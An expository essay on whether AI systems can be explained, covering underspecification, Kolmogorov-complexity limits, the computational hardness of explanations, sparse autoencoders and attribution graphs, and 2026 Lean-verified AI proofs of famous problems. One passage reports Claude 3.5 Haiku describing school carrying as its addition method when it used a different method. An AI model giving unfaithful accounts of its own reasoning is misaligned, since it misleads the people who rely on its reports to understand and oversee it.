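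Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, used heat maps more cautiously, only as a source of ideas. They narrowed down the ideas on 100 new photographs and tested the remaining ones on 400 more. Men had a slightly darker area around the disc and slightly more branching blood vessels than women. The largest difference was 0.3 standard deviations. If the measurements follow bell curves, someone who guessed a patient's sex from that feature alone would be right about 56% of the time. The design guards against chance findings much better than that of the Japanese study, which tested about 40 features on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. But it doesn't show that the network uses these differences.

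Some of the features the networks use may be specific to particular datasets. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model on 175,825 photographs. According to a review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on data from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got an AUC of only 0.80 in a mixed group of hospital patients. A more recent paper, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, predicted sex in patients with diabetic eye disease from a small training set. It suggests that the disease may add further differences between the sexes, so there may be no single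 set of features that the networks use.

### Many models that fit equally well

All these attempts assume there is one solution to explain. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman warned against this assumption in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Suppose a researcher has 30 measurements and wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting formulas will usually be almost as accurate as the best one. The researcher would draw a different conclusion from each about which measurements matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In 2021, *Interpretable Machine Learning* still listed the task of describing this set of good models among the field's ten main technical challenges.

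In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied how such models behave outside the conditions they were trained in. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out examples, even with the same data and type of model.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, while almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference, not β or D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.4 and D = 5 and when β = 0.25 and D = 20, so both models fit the early cases perfectly. But in the first, each patient initially infects two others and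 about 15% of the population is ill at the peak, while in the second each patient initially infects five and the peak is about 48%. Even if we had an entirely faithful explanation of each forecast, we couldn't tell from the early data which forecast to believe.

Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy on ordinary test pictures was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but any two of them gave different answers for 16% of the pictures. On coarsely pixelated pictures, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 2.4 points. The team also tested ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, and their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on photographs from familiar cameras.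 Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, but the extra variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007).

The clearest evidence that equally good models rely on different things comes from 100 versions of a language model that D'Amour's team trained to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then had each version compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". The difference between the two similarity scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the share of women in each profession in some versions, but only 0.3 in others.

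So an explanation applies to only one trained model. That is enough for a patient who wants to know why a particular system classified her as high-risk, but not for a scientist who wants to know how men's and women's retinas differ. The scientist would have to find the same feature in many equally good networks or, as in Delavari's study, in new measurements that don't depend on any network. A hospital that has checked one version of a model also cannot assume that a retrained version works the same way.

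D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from faults that any accurate model would learn from the training data. The asthma pattern is a fault of the second kind. Asthma patients in the pneumonia records really did die less often, so several kinds of model learned the pattern, and the researchers had good reason to think that the neural networks had too. Retraining with new random numbers would not have helped. Underspecification is easier to fix, because some of the equally good models may already behave as people want. In the sentence test, accuracy was only weakly related to reliance on gender, so a developer could choose a version that relies on it less and lose very little accuracy. But the developer would first have to think of testing for gender.

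## Whether every solution has a short explanation

Nobody has found a short account of AlphaGo's value network, or of what a retina reveals about a patient's sex. One argument that some systems have no such account doesn't depend on how hard anyone has looked. It has three premises:

- An explanation has to be shorter than the thing it explains.
- Some behaviour has no shorter description.
- Capable learned systems behave in this way.

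If all of these are true, some capable systems have no explanation, and better research tools will not change that.

Explanations have to be short partly by definition. A printout of every parameter reproduces everything a network does, but few people would call it an explanation. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, adds a practical reason. Researchers found early on that too much information overwhelms users, so the useful length of an explanation has a limit, which does not rise as the model grows. A simple counting argument proves that some behaviour has no shorter description, but the claim that this applies to the behaviour of capable systems is weak.

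### Counting short programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as f for every input. K(f) depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated f is. Rao (2025) repeats the standard proof in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Putting a translator in front of a program in one language turns it into a program in another, and this adds only the length of the translator, which is the same for every f.

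A function that gives a yes-or-no answer from three yes-or-no inputs can be fully described by a table of eight bits, one for each combination of inputs, so there are 2^8 = 256 such functions. There are only 31 programs of four bits or fewer: one of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two, eight of three and sixteen of four. Each program computes at most one function, so in any programming language, at least 225 of the 256 functions have no description that is half the length of their table or shorter.

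With 20 inputs, the table of answers has 2^20 = 1,048,576 bits, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables. Fewer than 2^1,048,566 programs are more than ten bits shorter than the table, and each produces at most one table, so fewer than one table in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. Fewer than one in 2^10,000, a number with over 3,000 digits, can be shortened by more than 10,000 bits, which is about 1% of the length. Almost every function of 20 inputs therefore has no description noticeably shorter than the full list of its answers.

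The definition also limits how short an exact explanation can be for functions that are not random. By Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation sufficiently shorter than K(f) must differ from f on at least one input. If it agreed everywhere, it would be a program for f shorter than K(f), the length of the shortest such program. This nearly restates the definition, but it shows that the limit depends on K(f), not on the size of the network. For example, a network with a billion parameters might only compute whether an odd number of 20 switches are up, which one sentence can explain exactly.

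### Why a trained network is not a random table

The counting argument applies to functions picked at random from all possible ones, and trained networks are not picked that way. At 32 bits per parameter, AlphaGo's policy network fits into 125 million bits. A Go board has 361 points that can each be empty, black or white, and a table listing the network's output for every arrangement would be more than 10^160 times longer. The network therefore computes one of the extremely rare functions that have a short description.

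The parameters of a network that learns purely from self-play, such as AlphaZero's, can be described in less space than it takes to list them. If the computers take their random numbers from a fixed formula and carry out every step in a fixed order, the training program and the formula's starting number are enough to reproduce every parameter exactly. K(f) is therefore no greater than the combined length of the program and that number. By Kolmogorov's measure, such a network is simple, and so are the chess endgame tables.

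So the argument against explanation, as it stands, fails for these systems. But Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short training program can still lie far outside Michie's human window. No counting argument shows whether trained networks have an explanation that fits inside that window.

Language models are a harder case because their recipe includes their training text. Sarkar estimates that GPT-3 learned from about 245 billion words, which would take a thousand people nearly four years to read at eight hours a day. The argument's claim about capable systems is right for what such a model has memorised, like birthdays, but nobody has shown that it also holds for abilities such as judging the tone of a letter.

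### What nobody can prove

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that, beyond a certain size, it is impossible to prove that a particular table of bits has no short description.

His argument uses a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some particular table has no program shorter than a million bits, and then prints that table. The search program needs only the axioms, the rules of proof and the number one million, so it fits on a few pages and is itself far shorter than a million bits. If it ever printed a table, the statement proved about that table would be false. So if the axioms prove nothing false, the search never finds such a proof. Nobody can therefore prove of any particular table for 20 inputs that it cannot be shortened by more than ten bits, although this is true of more than 99.9% of them.

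One short program that works is enough to show that a solution has a short explanation. Failed attempts to find one, like those to explain AlphaGo's move 37, can't prove that none exists, however many there are.

Chaitin's result does not apply directly to human explanations, because his proof depends on allowing programs to run for any length of time. An explanation that people can use has to be quick to apply, and with a time limit a computer could in principle try every short program to see whether any of them works. The practical obstacle is that there are too many programs to try. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, and 100 bits is roughly a dozen letters of text.

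### Trading length for error

People rarely need an explanation that is right about every input. Rao describes the trade-off with two functions:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any explanation with at most k bits

κ_f(δ) = the fewest bits an explanation needs for an error of at most δ

Both describe the same curve, which shows the smallest possible error for each allowed length of explanation. As the allowed length increases, this error stays the same or falls, and it reaches zero when the length is K(f).

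The shape of the curve depends on the measure of error. Rao's complexity gap theorem leads to a bound on worst-case error, the largest error on any input. This measure is crude for a yes-or-no function, because an explanation that is wrong about one input in a million scores as badly as one that is always wrong. Average error is usually more informative.

Suppose a machine has 20 switches and a lamp. The lamp is on when more than half the switches are up, except for 100 combinations, chosen at random, where it does the opposite. The majority rule fits in one sentence, but each exception takes 20 bits to list, so an exact explanation needs the rule plus about 2,000 bits. Without the list, the explanation is wrong for only one combination in about 10,500.

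A random table offers no such bargain, and the counting argument can be extended to show how bad the terms are. One explanation serves every table that differs from it in at most a share δ of the entries. For a table of N entries there are about 2^(H(δ)·N) of these, where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ). Serving nearly all 2^N tables therefore takes explanations of about (1 − H(δ))·N bits. For 20 inputs this gives:

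| Share of inputs the explanation gets wrong | Approximate length needed (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,049,000 |
| 1% | 964,000 |
| 10% | 557,000 |
| 25% | 198,000 |
| 50% | almost none |

Rao makes a much stronger claim, that explanations of almost every random function are wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs unless they are nearly as long as the table. That can't be right, because a program that stores the first 600,000 answers and gives "no" for everything else is far shorter than the table but wrong on only about 21% of the inputs. Still, an explanation needs almost 200,000 bits to be right on three-quarters of the inputs, when flipping a coin would be right on about half.

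Learned functions usually change more gradually than a random table, which makes them easier to describe briefly. For functions whose output cannot jump when the inputs change slightly, Rao describes dividing the range of each input into equal steps and storing one output for each resulting box. With ten steps, two inputs give 100 boxes, and the 46 facts about each pneumonia patient give 10^46. Rao argues that this growth helps explain why models with many inputs are hard to explain. But it shows only how many boxes are enough for this method, and other methods may need far fewer numbers. The model by Caruana and colleagues has 46 graphs of single facts and ten of pairs, which at ten steps per fact come to only 1,460 numbers. It can't represent every gradual function of 46 inputs, but it predicted deaths well.

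Explanations can also be shorter if they cover less. Rao defines a local explanation as one that needs to match the system only near a particular input. For a given length, the worst error near one input can't be larger than the worst error over all inputs, so by this measure explaining one decision is never harder than explaining the whole system.

Rao also concludes that regulators cannot write rules that combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow, and negligible error. If "unrestricted" is meant literally, it includes systems that behave like random tables, and the conclusion is hard to dispute. But it does little to help a regulator decide about a particular credit-scoring model, because that model may have a short and nearly exact explanation.

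### The cost of finding an explanation

A short explanation may exist and still take too long to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how fast a computer can answer questions people ask about a single decision. In its example, a journal uses machine learning to accept or reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted. The editor might reply that the system rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. This reply gives a sufficient reason, a set of facts that settles the decision even if all the others change.

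Barceló and colleagues compared three types of yes-or-no model: decision diagrams, which include decision trees; linear models; and neural networks.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
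| If some facts are fixed, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A method is "fast" if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check, but it is hard to be sure that there is none. The hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ are believed to be harder still, and would probably remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Solving a #P-complete problem means counting the solutions, which is usually harder than finding one.

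These results agree with the common view that neural networks are harder to explain, but the result for decision trees is surprising. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for linear models but NP-complete even for trees, which people often treat as the standard example of a readable model. Barceló and colleagues also show, by a finer measure and under a further unproven assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with six. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this approach from single decisions to the overall logic of a model.

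Researchers who look inside networks often search for a circuit, a small set of neurons responsible for some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard that search is. One version of the problem is to find, for a given network, input and number u, at most u neurons that produce the network's output without the rest. Trying every possibility is impractical, since even a network of 100 neurons has about 17 trillion sets of ten.

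Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and that the difficulty remains when the network is shallow. For many versions, a computer can't quickly find even an approximate answer, whether the circuit is allowed to be a fixed number of neurons too large or the answer only has to be probably right.

Instead of the smallest working circuit, a researcher can feasibly look for one that contains at least one neuron it cannot do without. If a computer removes neurons from the full network in a fixed order until none are left, the output is right at the start and presumably wrong at the end, so at some point removing a single neuron must break a working circuit. The computer can find such a point by testing the circuit halfway through the order, then repeatedly halving the stretch that begins with a working circuit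 and ends with a broken one. For a network with a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. The circuit it finds may still contain many useless neurons, but the researcher knows one whose removal breaks it.

### What the hardness results leave open

These results describe the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no fast method can solve it for every network, assuming P ≠ NP. The proofs use networks built to contain a known hard puzzle, and trained networks may be much easier. Engineers regularly solve NP-complete problems with hundreds of thousands of variables when they check chip designs, because real designs have structure that a program can exploit.

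Deciding whether a system can ignore one of its inputs without ever changing a decision is coNP-complete in general. But in *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) uses structure to answer this question exactly for a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier sees each picture as 16 blocks, each with one of four values, so there are about 4.3 billion possible pictures, too many to check comfortably one by one.

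The classifier is built from decision trees, which allows a shortcut. The trees' end points divide all possible pictures into boxes, and every picture in a box gets the same prediction. A set of blocks can be left out safely if no two boxes with different predictions overlap on all the remaining blocks. If two such boxes do overlap, leaving out those blocks would make two pictures look the same even though the classifier treats them differently. By comparing boxes, Simas found that the classifier needs 15 of the 16 blocks.

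On the 510 different pictures held out for testing, 11 blocks were enough. So "only 11 blocks matter" correctly describes how the classifier treated those pictures, but not how it treats all possible inputs, most of which presumably look nothing like digits. How useful that description is depends on what people will show the classifier. The example shows that a hardness proof for a whole class of systems can be irrelevant to a particular member of it, but not that large neural networks have equally helpful structure.

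Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers don't yet know which assumptions about real networks are safe. They also cite experiments in which popular search methods disagreed with each other or found circuits that didn't behave like the full network. Those failures could mean that the problem is hard in practice, or just that the methods are poor.

The results also concern how easily a computer can find an explanation, not how easily a person can understand it. A linear model with 10,000 weights does well in the comparison by Barceló and colleagues because a computer can sort the weights almost instantly, but no person could keep them all in mind. An explanation that took a computer years to find might fit in a sentence. Barceló and colleagues say that they tested whether one formal measure agrees with common opinion, and that they have not defined interpretability.

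### Readable features in language models

Experiments on real networks can show how much of their behaviour a readable account captures. The numbers that pass from layer to layer in a language model are called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites a list of them as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + Σ a_i d_i

Here x is the list of activations, b is a fixed starting point, each d_i is a pattern the autoencoder has learned, and a_i is how strongly that pattern is present. Training keeps the sum close to x while keeping all but a few of the a_i at zero for any piece of text. Researchers then look at the texts in which a pattern is strongest and try to name it.

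Researchers test how much an autoencoder's explanation leaves out by replacing the model's original activations with the autoencoder's sum of features, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much worse it predicts text. This is a practical case of the trade-off between an explanation's length and its error. In 2024, OpenAI ran this test on GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features. With the substitution, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

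That is a large loss for a change at a single point in the model, and it would remain even if people understood every feature perfectly. They are unlikely to, since spending one minute on each feature, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take one person about 133 years. But only a tiny fraction of the features are active for a particular piece of text, so explaining one output is more realistic than explaining the whole model.

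Anthropic tried this in 2025 with attribution graphs, which show how the features active in a single prompt influence each other and the answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its model Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation correctly predicted the effect of a change inside the network, which is good evidence that it is faithful.

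The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had chosen the prompts and judged the results themselves, and even the successful graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing. So the figure does not mean people can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour.

One of the graphs also showed why asking the model to explain itself is no substitute for tracing its computation. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The answer was right, but the explanation, though plausible, didn't describe the method the model had used.

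Both models are several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to how much researchers could explain about the best systems of 2026. They do show that a model can be partly explained, since researchers had a readable account of some of what these two did but not yet of the rest.

### Whether explanation is losing a race

Sarkar predicts that this second part will grow. He argues that explaining a prediction is a form of lossy compression, like saving a photograph at low quality. People can take in only so much, so the larger the model, the more an explanation has to leave out and the further it gets from what the model computed. Developers keep building larger models because they perform better. Sarkar concludes that methods of explanation probably have to keep improving as models grow more complex, and may never catch up.

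The arithmetic of compression supports his view. A page of text holds about 24,000 bits. AlphaGo's policy network is about 5,200 times that size, and GPT-3, at 16 bits per parameter, is more than 100 million times that size.

But the number of parameters doesn't measure how much an explanation has to convey. A large network can compute a simple function, as with the switches, and Sarkar himself mentions the hypothesis that large networks contain much smaller ones that could do the same work. Leaving out more detail also doesn't always make an explanation less accurate. The explanation of "Austin" ignores nearly everything in the model, yet it held up in an experimental test. Sarkar's own example from physics also counts against his view, since engineers accurately describe how a liquid flows with equations that ignore its particles.

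To test the prediction, someone would have to apply the same method to models of increasing size and see whether explanations of a fixed length become less accurate. The results for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot settle this, because they come from different methods and measure different things. They show that explanation was well behind the models, but not whether the gap was growing. Researchers have at least been able to apply the same kind of tool to larger models. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model in 2023, and OpenAI used them on GPT-4 the next year.

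Sarkar doesn't think that losing the race would be a disaster. People often accept partial explanations from each other. An employee can explain being late by saying that the bus didn't come, without describing what happened in their brain. Many uses of AI also have low stakes, and he cites interviews and diary studies in which people rarely wanted explanations from systems that recommend films or complete search queries. This is reasonable for low-stakes uses, but he also points out that the same general model may do both trivial and risky work. He expects most customers to choose a cheaper or more capable model over one that is easier to explain.

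## Proofs that are verified but not understood

A computer can verify that a mathematical proof is correct even when no person understands it. Nobody can test AlphaGo's value network or a medical classifier as thoroughly. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies released proofs of famous problems that computers had verified before anyone could explain them. The longest was 17.4 million lines of code. Five days later, a rewrite proved the same theorems in less than a hundredth of the length. The shorter version bears on the question, left open so far, of whether a machine's solution is long because the problem requires it or because nobody has yet found a shorter one.

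### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. The recent proofs use one called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains that Lean builds on a correspondence between logic and programming, in which a statement is a type and a proof is a program. A type is a kind of data, such as "whole number" or "list of names". Many programming languages reject a program that uses one type where another belongs.

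Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number m is even if m = 2a for some whole number a, so a proof that m is even consists of the number a and a proof of that equation. The theorem is then a small program that takes such a pair for m and another for n, and returns one for m + n:

(a, m = 2a), (b, n = 2b) ↦ (a + b, m + n = 2(a + b))

Lean checks the theorem by confirming that the program always returns a value of its declared return type. Here that requires a proof that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which Lean checks in the same way, and so on down to the axioms.

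Lean's kernel does this checking. Mathematicians rarely write out every step. They, or an AI model, write short commands called tactics, which Lean expands into the full proof. If a faulty tactic produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it, so only the kernel has to be right. It is small enough for programmers to write their own versions. Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but the same bug is unlikely to appear in several kernels written in different languages. Users can also export a finished proof and check it without the rest of Lean, a feature that de Moura (2026) lists in *Lean* alongside the small kernel.

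Proofs in Lean normally rest on at most three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a mathematician pick an object from any collection known not to be empty, and the third allows related objects to count as equal. A single command lists the axioms behind a theorem and shows any use of "sorry", the word an author writes in place of a missing proof.

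### The right proof of the wrong statement

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author claims. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, name it after the hypothesis, and prove it. Users can even redefine the whole numbers so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something different.

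The real Riemann hypothesis shows how much care a statement needs. It concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number s with real part above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Other formulas extend it to every s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, expresses this roughly as follows:

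for every complex s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns a stand-in value to ζ(1), which is mathematically undefined. A careless author might make a worse mistake by stating the hypothesis only for real parts above 1, where the series for ζ converges. The function has no zeros there, so Lean would accept an easy proof of a true but worthless statement.

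In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they put the zeta function and this statement into Mathlib, so experts had examined the wording well before anyone claimed a proof. Doshi-Velez and Kim's worry about goals that nobody has fully written down applies here too, but the problem is small enough for a person to manage, because people have to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof.

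### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians had argued about unreadable proofs for decades before AI produced any. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. They showed that every map contains at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of countries, and used a computer to confirm that none of these could occur in the smallest map needing more than four colours. The check took over a thousand hours of computing, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

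In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof at all. He held that a proof is convincing, can be written as a strict logical derivation, and is surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can read through and check all of it. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem also accepts a new idea of proof, in which part of the evidence is an experiment, the successful run of a computer program.

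The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. That seems right, but Tymoczko's point about evidence still stands, because people who have not surveyed the argument believe the theorem on the basis of a computer's output. How serious this is depends on the software. Appel and Haken relied on programs written for a single problem. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* dates the theorem's formal verification to 2005. Since then, belief in the theorem has rested mainly on the kernel of a proof assistant, which has also been tested through its use in many other proofs.

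Human checking has limits too. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, combined hundreds of pages with long computer calculations. According to the Indian Express article, referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it after years of work. Hales then turned to formal checking.

Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek went much further in 2016. They asked whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They found a colouring that works up to 7,824, which anyone with a computer can check, and proved that none works up to 7,825. The proof had to rule out 2^7825 colourings, a 2,356-digit number. Symmetry and logical shortcuts reduced the work to two days on a supercomputer, and a separate program checked the resulting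 200-terabyte proof. Nobody knows why colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825, and there may be no explanation much shorter than the search.

In each of these proofs, the authors understood the plan and could explain why checking the cases would settle the question. Only the checking was too large for people to do themselves. In the proofs of 2026, a machine also produced much of the plan, which makes them harder to understand in a different way.

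### Navier–Stokes: 166 pages that taught little

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can ever break down so that the equations stop working is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had found such a breakdown. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, and puts the cost at $6–10 million. The agents produced a 166-page manuscript and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that compiles without errors.

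Mathematicians believed the result but learned little from the proof. James Maynard of Oxford found it very hard to extract any understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said "the paper doesn't teach us much" yet, and that it does not show which parts are important, which are routine, or how the ideas connect. Some critics had grievances. Maynard had signed a protest by 25 Fields medallists, and Tristan Buckmaster, who called the paper terribly written, had been working on the same problem. But Gómez-Serrano's complaint is specific, and he expected the proof to be useful after serious rewriting.

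The paper is 166 pages long, and specialists regularly read longer ones, so its length wasn't the difficulty. A reader who doesn't know which steps matter most to the argument has to give all of them equal attention, and can confirm each one without learning how to prove anything else.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed in a study of 6 October that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

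If so, the theorem is still proved, but people have spent weeks studying a different argument from the one Lean checked, and it might contain a mistake. In the terms used for neural networks, the paper is not a faithful explanation of the verified proof. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was unfaithful in the same way.

In October, OpenAI also claimed to have proved part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, so outsiders can't check or understand it.

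### The Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed in a four-page statement on his website that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He released a Lean library instead of a conventional proof. *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (HeadTopics, 2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

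Alpöge began with a plan to adapt Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with transformations applied one after another. By Alpöge's account, Claude settled how many to use. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

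Alpöge said he had not mastered higher-rank automorphic forms, an advanced part of number theory. In a footnote he wrote that his account of Claude's parts, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Appel and Haken could have explained their whole strategy to a colleague, but Alpöge could explain only part of his and referred doubters to the Lean code for the rest.

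The Lean and Mathlib communities announced a day later that they had full confidence in the proof. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in English, goes through four criteria from a blog post of 12 November. That was eight days before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have chosen the criteria to suit this proof.

- The statement is right. It is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
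- The library compiles. Dozens of people built it without errors and got the same exported proof.
- The library proves that statement. The checkers put Mathlib's version in a file of its own, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the export.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The export contains no program that could interfere with a checker, so malicious code hidden in the library could not have affected the result.

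Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks. HeadTopics reports that the independent checker con-leche accepted the proof in about three minutes and another, nanoda, in about 28. A third, lean4lean, at first hit a step limit in five files but passed them after Sutherland raised the limit. He found that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that his run of Lean's own kernel on the full export was still in progress on 22 November. Techno-Science (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

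Understanding AI says that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs have unnoticed bugs. The statement could also be wrong, but it is one sentence built on definitions that many people have studied. The remaining doubt is probably smaller than for most long proofs that referees have read and approved. The library also proves the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all the functions that mathematicians include in that hypothesis.

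The Clay Institute requires a proof to be published in a suitable outlet, undergo at least two years of scrutiny, and gain general acceptance among mathematicians.

### From 17.4 million lines to 113,000

Alpöge first explained the missing paper by saying that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said the figure was a joke. Business Standard quotes him as saying in his defence that he finds very large numbers funny. It also quotes him on the code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He expected much of the code to turn out to be unnecessary.

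Volunteers had already started a project called rh-trim to look for the unnecessary parts. IT之家 reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the library, which is a little over a million lines. The rest builds the tools for it, and many of these are established theories that nobody had written in Lean. A specialist would know some of them from textbooks, so much of the length came from writing out known mathematics for a computer.

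The volunteers then used software to delete everything that the main theorems did not depend on, directly or indirectly. The trimmed version never compiled, and even if it had, it would have been only about 8% shorter than the original library.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published two rewritten versions he had made with colleagues and Claude. Sernau says he first replaced each definition with its full content, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. He could then simplify across file boundaries before packing the result into definitions again. Some parts, including those connected with Vandiver's conjecture in algebraic number theory, needed an entirely new argument. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while the people gave direction and advice.

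The 99.6% cut that press reports often cite, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, is not a like-for-like comparison, because only the first figure includes comments and blank lines. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives totals for the new versions, counted the same way as the original. The reading times below use those totals and assume ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, with no days off.

| Version | All lines | Code only | Files | Reading time |
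|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17,374,215 | about 15 million | 175,187 | 16.5 years |
| Rewrite for readability | 477,000 | 300,000 | 801 | 166 days |
| Compact rewrite | 113,000 | 76,000 | 792 | 39 days |

The compact version is about 154 times shorter than the original counting all lines, and almost 200 times shorter counting only code, if we take Sernau's figure of "about 15 million" for the original. Either way, a job that would have taken half a career now takes less than six weeks.

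Ten seconds is enough time to read a line but often not to understand it. A version written to be short may also pack more into each line, which is presumably why the version for readers is four times as long. The shortest proof, like the shortest program for a chess endgame table, isn't always the one that best fits Michie's human window.

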